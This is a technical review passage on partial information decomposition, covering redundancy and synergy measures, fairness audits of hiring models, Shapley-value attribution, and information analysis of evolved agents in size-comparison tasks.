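A measure that allows negative atoms can keep the identity property and ignore how the actions are labelled. But its atoms are then no longer shares of a total, and each negative atom needs its own explanation. For the parity agent, the negative atom corrects for double counting, while for the XOR agent under shared exclusions, it reflects misleading shared knowledge. A reader cannot tell from the numbers alone which explanation applies.

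Most measures violate the chain rule instead. This does not matter if the action has only one part, such as left or right. But if an agent chooses a direction and a speed, or updates several parts of its memory, the decompositions of the parts no longer add up to the decomposition of the whole. I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy for the robot's full action, but none for its direction and none for its speed given the direction. BROJA gives none for the full action, but 1 bit in total if the analyst decomposes the speed first and then the direction given the speed. It is safest to decide in advance which action to explain, decompose that, and avoid combining the result with decompositions of its parts.

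A measure can keep both non-negative atoms and the chain rule if it gives up re-encoding invariance. Matthias and colleagues construct such a measure by applying I_min to each part of the action in turn and adding the results. If the robot's log lists direction before speed, each sensor provides 1 bit of unique information and there is no redundancy or synergy. If the log lists speed first, there is 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. Two researchers with the same data in different formats would therefore disagree about whether the sensors work separately.

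Matthias and colleagues consider this the hardest property to abandon, since uncertainty about tomorrow's weather should not depend on whether the forecast uses Celsius or Fahrenheit. Daniel Chicharro's proposal to let redundancy depend on how the target is composed is more attractive for artificial agents, whose designers often know that one output controls the steering and another the speed. But the constructed measure needs the parts listed in order, and the wiring diagram rarely shows which output should come first.

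### Changing the lattice or the logic

Some researchers think the parity agent exposes a fault in the lattice that no choice of measure can fix. Liardi and colleagues suggest that the lattice cannot represent redundancy that exists among three inputs but not between any two of them.

*Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (Sevostianov and Feinerman, 2024) traces the problem to a rule that holds for sets but not for random variables. If a set shares an element with the union of two others, it shares that element with at least one of them. Input 3 of the parity agent, however, shares 1 bit with inputs 1 and 2 together but nothing with either alone.

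Sevostianov and Feinerman argue that, without that rule, the three 1-bit atoms in the 2014 proof are the same bit under three names, and that this bit belongs to every input. They add a second bit, a "ghost" atom, which belongs to no single input and appears when an observer has any two. The total is 2 bits, and no atom is negative. I_min gives the same amounts by quite different reasoning. In this account, one bit lies in all three inputs even though no two of them overlap, which is hard to explain to anyone who thinks of overlap in the usual way. They also give no general way to calculate the atoms' sizes, and they have not proved that a solution exists for every number of variables.

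Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, keep the three 1-bit atoms but change how they add up. For an action that reports all three inputs, they leave one of the three atoms out of the sum, which gives the correct total of 2 bits. However, they prove that no such rule works for agents in general, because two agents can have identical atoms but different amounts of information. In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), they likewise conclude that no choice of which atoms to sum can repair the lattice.

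Suppose a second agent carries out three independent one-bit commands. Each command arrives unencrypted through a different input, and the other two inputs carry an encrypted copy and its key. An observer can again get each bit either from one input or from the other two together, so this agent has the same three 1-bit atoms as the parity agent. But its inputs provide 3 bits about the action, while the parity agent's inputs provide 2.

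This is a strong objection to reading atoms as a list of which inputs can recover which information, but it is weaker against decompositions that allow negative atoms. In those, the atoms add up to the mutual information by definition, so the two agents cannot have identical atoms. The parity agent has −1 bit at {12}{13}{23}, and the other agent has 0.

Artemy Kolchinsky's approach, which the review also covers, defines redundancy and synergy separately and does not require the parts to add up to the mutual information. Matthias and colleagues object that the names of the parts then lose their meaning. They reason that anything input 1 reveals about the action is either also available from input 2 or not, so redundancy and unique information should add up to what input 1 provides.

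### Asking for less

A smaller decomposition can avoid the conflict by leaving out redundancy. In *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory*, Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019) divide the information among the inputs and their combinations according to what each adds, averaged over the possible orders of adding them. This is a variant of the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings fairly. A combination can be added only after its members, and it contributes only what they do not already provide. No contribution is negative, however many inputs there are.

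In the parity agent, the first input to enter adds 1 bit, the second adds 1 bit and the third adds nothing, so each gets two thirds of a bit on average. This divides the credit fairly, but it does not show that the agent can do without any one of the inputs. The method also gives half a bit to each input of the duplicate-input agent and to each of the two advisers who speak in turn. Only the duplicate-input agent receives the same message twice, so a researcher cannot use these numbers to find out whether an agent has a backup for a failed input.

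Some even simpler quantities need only mutual information. The redundancy–synergy index adds the information each input provides alone and subtracts what they provide together. For the parity agent it is 3 − 2 = +1 bit, which suggests redundancy. Co-information for three inputs adds the values for single inputs, subtracts those for pairs and adds the value for all three, which gives 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bit. Both calculations are correct and neither depends on a disputed definition, but they have opposite signs. Neither shows which inputs are involved, so both are more useful for comparing many agents than for explaining one.

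A researcher can also keep BROJA but apply it to only two sources at a time, one of which may be a group of inputs. Rauh and colleagues recommend this use and show that the information unique to input 1 never increases when the group it is compared with gains an input, and never decreases when the action gains another part. In the parity agent, input 1 has 1 bit of unique information compared with input 2 alone and none compared with inputs 2 and 3 together. Removing input 1 therefore loses no information about the action as long as both of the others remain. Unlike unique information, redundancy and synergy can each rise or fall when detail is added to the action.

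## A hiring model: protected attributes, feature attribution and causes

An employer's model receives two binary inputs, an applicant's gender and the result of a fair coin toss, and invites the applicant to an interview if exactly one of them is 1. This is the XOR agent again. Each input alone provides 0 bits about the decision, and I_min and BROJA both give 1 bit of synergy. An auditor who compares invitation rates will find that men and women are each invited 50% of the time. But changing any applicant's gender while keeping the coin result the same would reverse the decision.

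Whether this is unfair depends on what the second input stands for. If it is a coin flip, every applicant has the same chance and the model is a lottery. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) applies the same rule to an advertisement for a software engineering job, which reaches men with high coding skills and women with low ones. The probabilities are the same, but skilled women never see the advertisement. The decomposition detects a joint dependence that the audit of single inputs missed, but it gives 1 bit of synergy in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the lottery from the discrimination.

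### Disparity that the job can justify

US employment law allows some disparities if the employer can show a business necessity. For example, a fire service may test whether applicants can lift heavy weights, even if one group passes more often. But in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court ruled against aptitude tests that were not related to the job. Dutta and colleagues therefore divide a model's inputs into critical features, such as a coding test for a safety-critical software job, and general features, such as an aptitude test. They want to measure the non-exempt disparity, the part that the critical features cannot account for.

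To do this, they make the protected attribute Z the target. The sources are the decision Ŷ and the critical features X_c. What the decision reveals about an applicant's gender then has two parts:

I(Z; Ŷ) = redundancy with X_c + information unique to Ŷ

The redundant information is exempt because the critical features also contain it. Dutta and colleagues use the unique information, calculated with BROJA's minimisation, as their basic measure of non-exempt disparity.

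Dutta and colleagues test candidate measures on six small hiring models. In the table, Z is gender, U is coding ability and V is general knowledge, all independent fair bits. The last column gives their own judgement of whether each model has non-exempt disparity.

| Model | Critical feature | Decision or score | I(Z; Ŷ) | I(Z; Ŷ given X_c) | Unique to Ŷ | Non-exempt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
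| Biased coding test | Z + U | Z + U + V | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Biased aptitude test | U | U + Z + V | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.311 | Yes |
| Ability only | Z + U | U | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Advertisement, skill critical | U | Z XOR U | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Advertisement, nothing critical | None | Z XOR U | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Bias amplified | Z + U | Z | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The first two models produce identical scores and differ only in which test favours men. If the coding test favours men, it contains all the information about gender that the score contains, so the disparity is exempt. If the aptitude test favours men, the coding test contains no information about gender, so all 0.311 bits are unique to the score.

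Conditioning on the critical feature also separates these two models, but it fails on the third. In that model, the employer ignores the biased coding test and hires on ability, which it infers from samples of the applicant's code. Gender has no influence on the decision, but someone who knows both the test score and the ability can subtract one from the other to recover the gender. The score alone doesn't determine the gender half the time, so conditioning on it gives 0.5 bits. All 0.5 bits are synergy, which "controlling for" a variable always adds. Unique information excludes synergy and correctly gives zero.

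In the last model, gender affects the decision only through the coding test, so a rule that exempts every causal path through a critical feature would exempt all the disparity. But the coding test carries only 0.5 bits about gender, while the decision carries 1 bit, because the model uses another score, equal to ability, to remove ability from the test result and leave only gender. Unique information measures the extra 0.5 bits.

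Unique information misses both advertisements, however, because it can never exceed what the decision alone reveals, which is zero in these cases. Dutta and colleagues call this masked disparity. They call the measure conservative because it is zero whenever gender has no causal influence on the decision. That guarantee relies on their assumption that gender is independent of the other background factors. If gender and some factor had a common cause, a model that used only that factor could produce decisions correlated with gender, even though gender didn't influence them.

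### Two employers with the same records

A better formula cannot remove the blind spot as long as it uses only recorded data. Dutta and colleagues list six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have:

- It is zero if the protected attribute has no causal influence on the decision.
- It is positive if the decision has unique information about the attribute beyond the critical features.
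- It detects masked disparity, as in the advertisement, but is zero when the critical features fully account for the attribute's influence.
- It equals the total disparity if no feature is critical.
- It never rises when another feature becomes critical.
- It is zero if every feature is critical.

They prove that no measure based only on the observed variables can have all six properties. The proof compares two employers that each record gender, a coding test result and a decision. At the first, a clerical error reverses the test results of one gender, and the model uses gender to undo the error, so it hires on true ability. At the second, the test results are correct, but the model reverses them for one gender. In both sets of records, gender and the test result are independent fair bits and the decision is their XOR, so the joint distributions are identical. Yet the first property requires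 the measure to be zero for the first employer, and the third requires it to be positive for the second. Only the applicants' true ability, which neither employer recorded, distinguishes the two cases.

Dutta and colleagues' solution is a measure that includes such background factors. They define total disparity as the information that the decision and the background factors together provide about gender. To find the non-exempt part, they split the background factors into two groups, U_a and U_b, and take the smallest value over all possible splits:

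M = min Uni((Z, U_a) : (Ŷ, U_b) | X_c)

Here Uni is BROJA's unique information, with the pair (Z, U_a) as target. This measure has all six properties. It gives 1 bit both for the advertisement in which skill is critical and for the biased aptitude test, where 0.311 bits are visible in the score alone and 0.689 are masked. But calculating it requires the true causal model, including factors that may be unmeasured. The six properties also don't determine the measure's scale, as Dutta and colleagues acknowledge, because they mostly concern when the measure should be zero and whether it should rise or fall.

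### Using the measure in training

Dutta and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated data with a known causal model, and penalised the networks for different kinds of disparity. When most of the disparity was masked, penalising unique information had little effect. Penalising conditional mutual information helped when the critical feature masked it. But when the historical labels were unbiased, the same penalty responded to disparity that did not exist, reduced accuracy considerably and slightly increased the real non-exempt disparity.

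To make the training penalty easy to compute, Dutta and colleagues used an approximation to BROJA. They estimated mutual information from correlations and took the redundancy to be the smaller of I(Z; Ŷ) and I(Z; X_c). This minimum ignores which outcomes each source is informative about. It is exact for jointly Gaussian variables and otherwise gives the lowest possible unique information. A model could therefore escape the penalty if its decisions and the coding test revealed gender equally well on average but for different applicants.

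Later work extends the approach beyond hiring. *A Review of Partial Information Decomposition in Algorithmic Fairness and Explainability* (Dutta and Hamman, 2023) describes banks that train a loan model together without pooling their data. If the model approves only men at one bank and only women at the other, there is no disparity overall but 1 bit at each bank, which is pure synergy between the decision and the bank. If one bank has only male customers and the other only female, and the model approves everyone at the first and no one at the second, there is 1 bit of disparity overall but none at either bank, which is pure redundancy.

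*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) uses the same three kinds of information to analyse conflicts between fairness criteria. In its zip code example, each digit alone may reveal nothing about race, although the full code reveals a lot. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) applies unique information to misleading features in training data, so the target is the label rather than a protected attribute.

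### Shapley values

Many explanations of machine learning models give each input a single number, usually a Shapley value. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the prediction, averaged over every order. The XOR model's average prediction is ½. For an applicant it invites, revealing the first input leaves the prediction at ½, and revealing the second raises it to 1. Each input comes second in half the orders, so each gets ¼. For a rejected applicant, each gets −¼.

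Shapley values therefore show that gender matters, which the audit of single inputs did not, but they don't show whether it acts alone or in combination with the other input. In a model that averages two such inputs, each also gets a Shapley value of ¼ when both are 1, even though each raises the score independently of the other. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) makes the general criticism that Shapley values fail to separate these three kinds of contribution.

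But feature attribution sometimes reveals more than decomposition. Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022), in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, use Shapley values to divide the disparity I(Z; Ŷ) among a model's features. The first version of their method requires access to the model and holds absent features constant. In the advertisement example, the decision reveals gender completely when skill is held constant, but reveals nothing about gender when skill varies. Gender therefore gets +½ bit and skill gets −½ bit. The negative value shows that skill hides the disparity that gender creates.

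Their second version needs only the data. It replaces the model's response with the redundancy between the decision and each set of features, meaning the information about gender that both carry. In the advertisement example, it assigns zero to both features, so the decomposition misses discrimination that direct access to the model reveals.

### What pairwise interaction scores leave out

Shapley interaction scores compare the effect of revealing a pair of inputs together with the sum of their separate effects. People commonly read a positive score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. For an applicant whom the XOR model invites, the score is 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = +½. For a rejected applicant, it is 0 − ½ − ½ + ½ = −½. People would therefore see synergy when the model invites an applicant and redundancy when it rejects one, although the rule is the same. Measuring the prediction's accuracy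 instead of the prediction itself avoids this problem and gives +½ in both cases.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves that pairwise scores also fail for the parity of three independent bits. No pair of inputs gives any information about the parity, so all the interaction is among the three. Some scores, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, give every pair zero. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, spread the three-way effect over the pairs and give each +¼ or −¼.

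They propose recording each input's gain, which is how much it reduces the model's error, in every context, meaning every set of other inputs already present. An input's uniqueness is its smallest gain in any context. Its redundancy is its gain on its own minus its smallest gain, and its synergy is its largest gain minus its gain on its own. Each of the three parity inputs has no uniqueness, no redundancy and ½ unit of synergy, measured in squared error instead of bits.

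The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Aghilar and colleagues state that it is not a universal impossibility result, and they extend it only to systems whose interactions all involve at least three inputs. A score for the whole triple would detect the parity rule, so the failure comes from scoring nothing larger than a pair. Their three quantities describe one input's gains across contexts, unlike the atoms in the redundancy lattice. Uniqueness can be negative because an input can make a prediction worse.

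In tests on small trained networks, the method found synergy in the three active inputs and separated them from an irrelevant fourth. Aghilar and colleagues report that it recovered up to 411 times as much interaction as the pairwise scores, but the ratio is large mainly because those scores are close to zero, as the theorem predicts.

The results on 880 chest X-rays are weaker. One test removes the image regions a method ranks as important and tracks the model's output, where lower is better. The new method scored 0.269 against 0.332 for Grad-CAM, a standard way of highlighting important regions. But a random map also beat Grad-CAM, scoring 0.309, so beating Grad-CAM on this test is weak evidence that the method works. The method was no better than Grad-CAM at pointing to the disease, and a plain gradient map did much better than both. Aghilar and colleagues also applied the method to attention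 heads in the language model GPT-2.

### An input that the model never reads

Suppose a hiring model receives a coding test result and a recruiter's rating. In the employer's records the two always agree, and each is positive half the time. The model uses only the test result. The records match those of a duplicate-input agent, so their decomposition gives 1 bit of redundancy and no unique information.

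Now an engineer replaces each rating with a coin toss and runs the model again. The test still carries 1 bit about the decision, but the rating carries none. If the atoms are non-negative, the redundancy must be zero and the test's 1 bit must all be unique information. The model is unchanged, and both decompositions are correct for the inputs they describe.

The same experiment separates other rules that the records could not distinguish. The table gives the I_min and BROJA values, in bits, for redundancy, information unique to the test, information unique to the rating, and synergy.

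| Rule | In the records | With a randomised rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read only the test | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Read only the rating | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Require both to be positive | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.311, 0, 0, 0.5 |

The choice of measure still matters after the intervention. When the model reads only the test, both pointwise measures still report redundancy, as they did for the agent that ignores its second input. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) makes all inputs independent and uniformly distributed, and states that redundancy then vanishes. Each input's unique information is then its mutual information with the outcome, and synergy is the remainder. For the rule that requires both inputs, this gives 0.311 bits of unique information each and 0.189 bits of synergy. I_min and BROJA do report redundancy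 for this rule, because a rule can create redundancy between independent inputs. The redundancy therefore vanishes because of how it is defined, not because of the intervention alone.

*Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) calls its quantities causal but calculates them from observed probabilities. Jansma objects that causal claims require interventions. The unread rating supports his objection, because no calculation on the records can show that the model ignores it. His own method starts from the largest change in the expected outcome that setting a group of inputs could produce. If the model copies one input, all the causal power is unique to that input.

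Jansma's results still depend on how often the other inputs take each value. When the inputs to an OR rule are mostly 0, causal power is largely redundant, because switching either input to 1 will probably change the outcome. When they are mostly 1, it is largely synergistic, because changing the outcome to 0 usually requires setting both inputs to 0. Intervening breaks the correlation between inputs, but the researcher still has to choose a distribution for them.

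### Observed or randomised inputs

People who use Shapley values face the same choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes interventional values, which show how the prediction would change if someone set an input to a baseline value, from conditional values, which show how the expected prediction changes once someone observes an input. The two match only when the inputs are independent.

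A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change needs the interventional answer. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) found that interventional values were better for changing a model's prediction, while observational values recovered more of the relevant features in biological data when the model was sparse. In the hiring example, improving the recruiter's rating would not help an applicant, even if the rating predicts past decisions well.

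An employer considering removing the test needs the observational answer. Dutta and colleagues give a version of this case in which two identical course scores both reflect gender and the model uses only the first. Their interventional measure attributes ½ bit of disparity to the first score and none to the second, while their redundancy-based measure attributes ¼ bit to each. If the employer drops the first score and retrains, the new model can use the second and reproduce the same disparity. The second score's ¼ bit reflects this risk. Dutta and colleagues call it a "potential" contribution because it does not show that the current model uses the score.

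Crediting inputs that the model doesn't read can also help detect proxies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders use neighbourhood as a proxy for race. A conditional value can assign influence to race even if the model never reads it.

Randomising inputs can produce applicants who could not exist. If the test and the rating always agree, the model was not trained on any applicant with a positive test and a negative rating. This does no harm if the model ignores the rating, but a neural network that uses both inputs may respond to such an applicant in ways that don't reflect how it treats real ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a compromise that intervenes only within realistic combinations of inputs, but this cannot separate the effects of two inputs that always agree.

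Randomising a model's inputs also does not show whether the model treats women worse. The biased aptitude test gives men an extra point. If an engineer assigns aptitude scores at random, the scores no longer depend on gender, so the model's decisions carry 0 bits about it. But women who took the real test would still score a point lower than equally able men. To find the effect of gender, the engineer would have to change gender itself and let the test scores change with it, which requires a causal model of how those scores arise.

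## An evolved agent that compares the sizes of two objects

A simulated agent is easier to study than an employer's records, because a researcher can record every variable, change any of them and run the same trial again. In *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents*, Beer and Williams (2015) evolved agents that watch two objects fall, one after the other. If the second object is the smaller of the two, the agent has to catch it, and if it is the larger, the agent has to avoid it. They gave two explanations of how an agent does this, one using information theory and the other using the mathematics of dynamical systems.

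The agent slides left and right along a line while the objects fall towards it, and it detects them with rays that register distance. A small recurrent network connects the rays to the motors. Each neuron i in such a network has an internal state yᵢ that changes continuously:

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + sensory input

The first term on the right makes the state fade. The sum adds the outputs of all the neurons, weighted by the connection strengths w, and the function σ keeps each output between 0 and 1. The time constant τ sets how slowly a neuron responds, and θ shifts the range in which the neuron is sensitive. A slow neuron, or a loop of neurons that keep each other active, can therefore preserve a trace of the first object after it has gone.

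An evolutionary algorithm sets these numbers. It scores a population of networks on the task, copies parameters from the better ones to the worse ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The score depends on whether the agent catches and avoids the right objects, not on how it remembers the first object, so the researchers have to find that out afterwards.

### Why the agent needs both sizes

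The task can be decomposed before examining the agent, with the two sizes as sources and the correct response as the target. Suppose an experimenter draws both sizes independently and uniformly from the same range. If the first object is large, the second is probably smaller, so the first size alone provides 0.279 bits of information about the correct response. The second size alone provides the same amount.

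*Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks* (Candadai and Izquierdo, 2020) uses a similar task in which the first stimulus is between 3 and 11 and the second is always one unit larger or smaller. If the first is a whole number and all nine values are equally likely, it carries no information about the correct response. The second carries a little, because 2 or 3 must be the smaller of the pair and 11 or 12 must be the larger.

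| How the sizes are paired | First alone | Second alone | Both | Redundancy | Unique to second | Synergy | Best score without memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 0.279 | 0.279 | 1 | 0.279 | 0 | 0.721 | 75% |
| One unit apart | 0 | 0.222 | 1 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.778 | 61% |

I_min and BROJA agree on both rows, and the first size has no unique information in either one. Most of the information about the correct response is synergy, and since the objects fall at different times, the agent needs some way to retain the first size until the second object falls. The last column gives the score of an agent that responds only to the second object. When the sizes are independent, such an agent is right three times in four if it catches small objects and avoids large ones, so a fairly high score would not prove that an agent compares the sizes.

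### Following a size through the agent

For this agent, the target is the size of an object, and the sources are the variables that might carry information about it, such as a neuron's output or the agent's position. The network is deterministic, so the probabilities have to come from varying the stimulus. Izquierdo, Williams and Beer (2015) describe the procedure in *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, which models a nematode worm steering towards salt. They presented 2,200 changes in salt concentration, spread evenly over the range the worm meets as it moves, and recorded every neuron throughout. This gave them a table of stimuli and neural outputs for each moment, from which the mutual information at that moment can be calculated.

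Plotting this information over time shows when a variable gains or loses information about the stimulus, which an average over the whole trial would hide. *Information Dynamics of Evolved Agents* (Williams and Beer, 2010) had already used this kind of analysis to follow information through an agent's network, body and surroundings.

Specific information gives a separate curve for each stimulus. Suppose there are four equally likely sizes, and a neuron has a distinct response to each of the two smallest but the same response to both of the largest. It carries 1.5 bits on average, but 2 bits about each small size and 1 bit about each large one. An agent that relied on this neuron could not compare the two largest objects, and the average alone would not explain why. Similarly, Izquierdo and colleagues found that the neck angle in the worm model carried more information about small changes in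 concentration than about large ones, and more about increases than about decreases.

Researchers often use transfer entropy to find out where a variable got its information. Transfer entropy measures how much a source's present state adds to a prediction of the variable's next state when the variable's own present state is already known. Conditioning on the variable's present state adds synergy, so *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (Williams and Beer, 2011) splits transfer entropy into two parts. The state-independent part is unique to the source, and the state-dependent part is synergy between the source and the variable's present state.

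Two memory cells illustrate the difference. One copies each incoming bit, and the other flips its stored bit whenever the incoming bit is 1. If the stored and incoming bits are independent and fair, the transfer entropy is 1 bit for both cells, all of it state-independent in the first and state-dependent in the second. The size-comparing agent needs some state-dependent transfer because it has to approach the same second object if the first was larger and move away from it if the first was smaller.

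### Memory in the neurons or in the body

Agents that perform the task about equally well can store the first object's size in different places. Beer's talk about the work, *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, describes both "largely disembodied" and "strongly embodied" strategies. Some of the agents that Williams and colleagues evolved in 2008 moved away from the first object by a distance that depended on its size. According to *Information theoretic analysis of computational models*, their position then carried nearly perfect information about the object's size. The same guide cites Beer and Williams's 2015 study as another example of agents that keep a memory in their position.

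With the other strategy, the first object's size persists in neural activity. Beer and Williams tracked the information each neuron carried about this size to find out where that information remained when the first stage ended.

An agent that uses its position to remember the first object's size still uses its neurons to store and retrieve that information. Its sensors and neurons first turn the size into a movement. When the second object falls, how it appears to the agent's rays depends on both the object's size and the agent's position, so information about the first object returns to the network through the sensors. A researcher who recorded only the neurons between these two steps could find little trace of the first size and wrongly conclude that the agent had forgotten it.

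*How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents* (2021) supports measuring the body as well. In its simulated agents, which had sensors of adjustable length, the controller integrated less information the more the agent interacted with its environment. Low integrated information in the controller can therefore mean that the body and surroundings help produce the agent's behaviour.

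If the agent's position and neural activity both reveal the first object's size, the information is redundant, and a decomposition cannot show which of them the agent uses. A researcher could find out by moving the agent sideways after it senses the first object and before it senses the second, without changing its neural activity. If the agent relies on position, the move should change some of its decisions.

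### How two sizes become one decision

While the second object falls, the relevant target is its size relative to the first (smaller or larger). Beer and Williams measured how much information a neuron carried about this target at each moment. The resulting curve shows when the network has combined the two sizes into a comparison it can act on.

This is a stricter test than finding information about both sizes somewhere in the network. When the sizes are drawn independently, a neuron that depends on only one of them can carry at most 0.279 bits about relative size. A neuron that carries more must reflect both, although the sizes may have been combined earlier, in another neuron or in the way the agent's position affects its sensors.

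Beer and Williams's dynamical explanation shows how the network arrives at the decision. It treats the network's state as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron, so each trial traces a path. If the sensory input stayed constant, the network would settle into a stable pattern called an attractor. In a real trial the input keeps changing, so the attractors change too. Beer and Williams calculated the attractors that each momentary input would produce if held fixed, and then followed the network's actual path as those attractors changed. They call this method a quasistatic approximation.

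Early in the second object's fall, the paths from all trials head towards a single attractor. Later there are two attractors, a change called a bifurcation, and the paths separate into two bundles, one for catching and one for avoiding. If two trials have the same second object but different first objects, only the state that the first object left in the network or the body can send them into different bundles.

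The distance between paths connects the two explanations. A neuron carries information about the first size to the extent that paths from different first sizes have different values on that neuron's axis, so the information rises as those paths separate and falls as they converge. In Beer and Williams's agent, the neuron's information about relative size was highest when the catching and avoiding bundles were furthest apart.

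Neither explanation can replace the other. Mutual information depends on a whole set of trials, so it cannot be calculated from a single path, and it does not show what makes the paths diverge. The dynamical equations do show this for any single trial, but finding which sizes an observer could tell apart by looking at the neuron requires comparing paths from different trials.

### Does the agent process information?

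The double explanation was a response to a long dispute in cognitive science. In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued that some systems are better described by dynamics than by computation. His example was the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates a steam engine. Its arms rise and fall with the engine's speed and adjust the steam supply, which in turn changes the speed. Van Gelder thought this continuous mutual influence was too subtle to describe as one thing representing another, and that any division of it into computational steps would be arbitrary.

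Beer instead treats information theory and dynamical systems theory as ways of analysing any system, so that the useful questions are what each explains and how the explanations relate. *Counting with Cilia*, a philosophical paper on basal cognition, builds on this conclusion to argue that computation and autopoiesis, a living system's production of itself, can be found in the same system.

The evolved agent also weakens the argument from continuity. Its equations are as smooth as the governor's, yet its paths divide into two distinct bundles. In 2007, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer found even clearer steps in a three-neuron circuit that learned which of two smells predicted edible food. After each smell or reward, the circuit's states clustered in separate regions, and the researchers could summarise its normal operation as a machine that switches between a few discrete states. Smooth equations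 therefore do not rule out a useful description in steps, though whether one exists depends on the system.

It is harder to say whether remembering the first object requires an internal representation of it. Brancazio and Meyer (2023) argue in *Minimal model explanations of cognition* that Beer's models expose mistaken assumptions about which behaviours need internal representations, and that the models can provide genuine dynamical explanations. The agents that use position are good evidence that a memory need not be inside the network. But a defender of representation can reply that the position represents the object's size, since it varies with the size and guides the later decision. On that view, the example shows only that the representation can be outside the network, not that there is none.

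Measuring information does not settle this either, because both sides can accept that the angle of the governor's arms carries information about the engine's speed. Calling a system dynamical is also not enough. Beer writes in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is, on its own, too weak to be a scientific theory of anything.

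### Random networks with the same predictive information

Candadai and Izquierdo asked whether information in a network is a sign of competence. They measured predictive information, which they define as the mutual information between a network's present state and a future stimulus. Neuroscientists often take predictive information as a sign that an organism has adapted to its environment.

The first experiment compared two extremes. In one, 100 evolved networks produced rhythmic activity that drove a simple environment. In the other, 100 random networks passively received recordings of those rhythms. Both groups had similar predictive information, although only the evolved networks generated the rhythm.

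To tell them apart, Candadai and Izquierdo decomposed the information that the present network state carries about the future stimulus. The sources were the present network state N, the earlier network state N′ and the earlier environment E′. They calculated the transfer from the environment as

R({N}{N′E′}) − R({N}{N′})

where R is the redundancy about the future stimulus, measured with I_min. The first term is everything in the present state that was available from the earlier network and environment together, and the second removes what the earlier network could supply alone. Swapping N′ and E′ in the second term gives the transfer from the network. Candadai and Izquierdo call these transfers "unique", but each also includes the synergy between the two earlier states, so the two transfers overlap.

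The decomposition identified the correct source in both groups, but only at the start of a trial. The network and environment soon synchronised, after which either was enough to predict the next stimulus and the information became redundant. Averaging over a trial hid the difference because most of the trial came after synchronisation.

The second experiment used the size-comparison task, with numbers in place of falling objects. A network of three neurons received the first stimulus for 5 time units, nothing for 10, and the second stimulus for 5. It had to output +1 if the second stimulus was larger and −1 if it was smaller. Candadai and Izquierdo evolved 100 successful networks. The best one classified every test trial correctly but scored 93.12%, only because its outputs were not exactly +1 or −1.

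In the best network, information about the first stimulus at first came only from the environment, then became redundant as the network encoded it. During the delay, the network was the only source. The information became redundant again when the second stimulus arrived, because the second stimulus also roughly reveals the first.

In the whole-number version of the task, a network that remembers the first stimulus perfectly has 3.17 bits of information about it. Of these, 2.39 bits are redundant because the second stimulus also provides them, and the remaining 0.78 bits are unique to the network's memory. An observer of the second stimulus needs exactly those 0.78 bits to determine whether it is larger or smaller than the first, so the unique part of the memory is what matters for the decision, even though it is the smaller part.

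Candadai and Izquierdo then gave the task to 100 random networks, none of which could perform it. Averaged over the task, the random networks had about as much predictive information as the evolved ones. While the first stimulus was present, both groups had the same amount of information about the second. The second stimulus is always close to the first, so any network that reacts to the first also has predictive information about the second. In the whole-number version, knowing the first stimulus exactly gives 2.39 bits of information about the second but none about which response will be correct.

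At the end of the delay, the evolved networks still had the information, while the random ones had lost much of it. This difference disappeared when averaged over time. Retaining the first stimulus is necessary for these networks to perform well but not sufficient, because a network could retain it perfectly and still give the wrong answer every time.

Predictive information can also fall without any loss of ability. Candadai and Izquierdo let the second stimulus take nine values, instead of two, for each first stimulus. The same evolved networks still performed the task without further training, but their predictive information dropped significantly because the first stimulus now gave less information about the second.

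Under a different definition, information can even fall as agents improve. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) measured predictive information between an agent's sensors and its motor outputs one step later, in a task that required memory. In one type of evolved network, this information fell as the network's actions came to depend less on what the sensors had just registered. By contrast, *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that causal emergence, which it measures using information decomposition, predicts the final reward of reinforcement learning agents. Each measure therefore has to be tested on each task to see whether it tracks competence.

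Even the test at the end of the delay would not apply directly to Beer and Williams's agents, because Candadai and Izquierdo's networks had no body and could not influence what they sensed during the comparison task. An agent that stored the first size only in its position could still catch the right objects with as little information in its neurons at the end of the delay as a random network has.

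## A reinforcement learning agent that uses memory and observation

Candadai and Izquierdo's networks had to remember the first stimulus because it was gone by the time they needed it. Other agents may have the same information in both their current observation and their memory. Such an agent can act well using either, and its score won't show which one it uses until a sensor fails or the world changes.

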